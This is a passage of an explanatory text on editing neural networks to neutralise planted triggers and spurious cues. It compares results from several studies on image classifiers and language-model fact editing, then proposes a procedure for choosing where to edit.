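In the first tests, Yang and colleagues planted a trigger in the training data. They blended a browser's logo into 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.1% of those in ImageNet, and gave these images a false label. The trained networks then assigned most images with the logo to the false class. The table shows overall accuracy, followed by the share of images on which the trigger still worked. The fine-tuning baseline retrained only the last convolutional layer. A-ClArC is related to P-ClArC but adds the cue's internal direction during fine-tuning instead of removing it.

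| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.7%, 99.9% | 69.1%, 87.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.8%, 73.1% | 66.0%, 79.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6%, 13.2% | 68.4%, 21.9% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 90.0%, 6.2% | 65.4%, 8.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.5%, 6.3% | 67.2%, 8.7% |
| Edit of the last layer | 1 | 92.9%, 2.6% | 67.9%, 3.0% |
| Edit of the located layers | 1 | 93.7%, 1.3% | 66.8%, 1.6% |
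| Edit of the located layers | 20 | 93.6%, 0.3% | 68.8%, 0.1% |

Editing with one cleaned image disabled the trigger almost completely, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With 20 images, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Editing the last layer every time worked nearly as well as editing the located layers, so most of the benefit came from the kind of edit and not from the choice of layer. Locating the layer mattered more with a second logo on ImageNet, where the trigger still worked on 15.2% of images after editing the last layer and on 6.2% after editing the located layers.

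Yang and colleagues also tested spurious cues that come with the correct label. They added the logo to about half of one class's training images, and in a test on skin lesions they used the coloured patches that appear in some photographs of benign lesions. The numbers show by how many percentage points the cue raised accuracy on the affected class, so zero is ideal:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
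|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 images | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC, 20 images | 2.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Edit of the last layer | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Edit of the located layers | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The edits used one cleaned image each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten for the skin lesions, where the researchers covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Overall accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, and rose by one point on skin lesions. A small gap alone does not make an edit successful. P-ClArC reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.2 points, but its accuracy on the affected class fell from 94% to 17%.

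Yang and colleagues tested attribution's choice of layer directly by editing each layer of 12 networks in turn and ranking the results. Attribution had picked the best layer in four of five networks with 8 candidate layers, four of five with 16, and one of two with 12. These rates are far above chance, but they come from few networks. The best layer was always among the five that attribution ranked highest.

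Someone must already know the fault, because the method needs an image with the cue and a copy without it. The model must also handle the clean copy correctly, because the edit only redirects the image with the cue to a response the model has already learned. All the tests used images.

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, always edit the last layer, so they don't have to choose one, and change just one weight per class. To find that weight, they copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background. They score each last-layer weight by the activations and gradients that the spurious feature produces there, giving higher scores to weights that serve few other purposes. Then they change the top-scoring weight in the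 original network.

If $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights for one class and $w_j$ is the chosen weight, the full edit replaces $w_j$ with

$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

This makes the class's decision boundary perpendicular to its old position. If the weights are 2 and 1, for example, editing the first changes it to −1. A full edit is usually too strong, so Hakemi and colleagues move the weight only part of the way, about 13% on Waterbirds (birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds) and 65% on CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature).

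| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

These are strong results for such a small change, but the method needs more information than the table shows. Training the copy took 16,788 images with labelled backgrounds for Waterbirds and 202,599 with labelled gender for CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues say the method needs no group labels, but their rule for choosing the edit's strength depends on accuracy on the worst group, which nobody can measure without those labels.

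Editing one weight is also not enough when the unwanted feature shares parts with other features. In a network that sorts digits into odd and even, the edit could remove the contribution of every digit except 3. Hakemi and colleagues suspect that 3 has no high-level features of its own, because 8 contains them all. They also found that gender and hair colour in CelebA were more entangled than the backgrounds and animals in the other two collections. This is consistent with the stronger edit and weaker result on CelebA.

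Yang and colleagues also tested their method on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2% with ten cleaned images. This doesn't show that the single-weight edit is better, because the two teams started from different networks, and Group DRO reached only 63.6% in Yang and colleagues' comparison, against 91.4% in the other team's.

### Whether locating a behaviour helps to edit it

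It seems obvious that a developer should edit a model where it stores the thing to be changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.92.
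2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations around one layer. The more of the lost probability this recovers, the more information about the fact the layer is taken to carry.

They then used ROME, a rank-one editing method, to replace each of 652 facts with a false one, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

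Edits succeeded at almost every layer tested, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, and found that tracing results were related to success when the edit closely resembled the tracing procedure, with noise added to the subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

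The second loan network shows how this can happen. Its first unit has the larger effect on the output, but the useful edit is at the second unit. Causal tracing measures where information passes through the network, and an edit can work anywhere it can override or cancel that information.

#### Later replies

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successfully editing part of a model to change a behaviour shows that the behaviour is located there. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between words. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 heads linked to truthful answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than the same edit to random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads worked just as well, and both sets did about as well as adjusting the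 full model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough on their own, and the probes had singled out none of the five. The heads chosen by probes kept only a slight advantage, in the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers.

The location that causal tracing finds can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences expressed it. These are single examples, but an edit has to work for all wordings, so a location that moves by up to eight layers is a poor guide to where to edit.

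*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33. These correlations are across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact, so even 0.98 doesn't contradict their finding. The layers used for editing were chosen by trying them out.

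The success of Yang and colleagues is compatible with all this, because their score estimates how much a particular edit would change the output at each layer, not where the network stores a cue. They checked the estimate by making the edits. By Wang and Veitch's argument, a successful repair still doesn't prove that the chosen layer caused the fault, but a developer who only wants to repair the model doesn't need that proof.

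### A procedure for editing

Attribution is useful here for shortening the list of places to try. A developer who has confirmed a fault by changing inputs can proceed as follows:

1. **Propose.** Rank layers or internal features by attribution and keep the top few. Compute the attributions on the model itself where possible, since those for a probe may describe only the probe. Add the last layer and some randomly chosen components for comparison.
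2. **Select.** Ablate, steer or edit each candidate and measure how much the fault shrinks in the model's own output. Optimise the edit equally well for every candidate, or a poor edit may make a good location look bad. If the random components do as well, the attribution has not helped, and the developer can choose the edit with the fewest side effects.
3. **Decide.** Run the same tests as after retraining, on data that played no part in the first two steps. Add cases without the fault and, for language models, other wordings. Set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, and restore the old weights if the edit exceeds it.

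In the second loan network, attribution would rank the first unit highest. Ablating that unit would halve the postcode's effect but also remove debt's effect entirely, so the lender would reject the edit and try the second unit. Changing the second unit's output weight to −10 would pass a test on debt but fail one on missed payments, which the edited model ignores. The lender would have to retrain the model to fix that.
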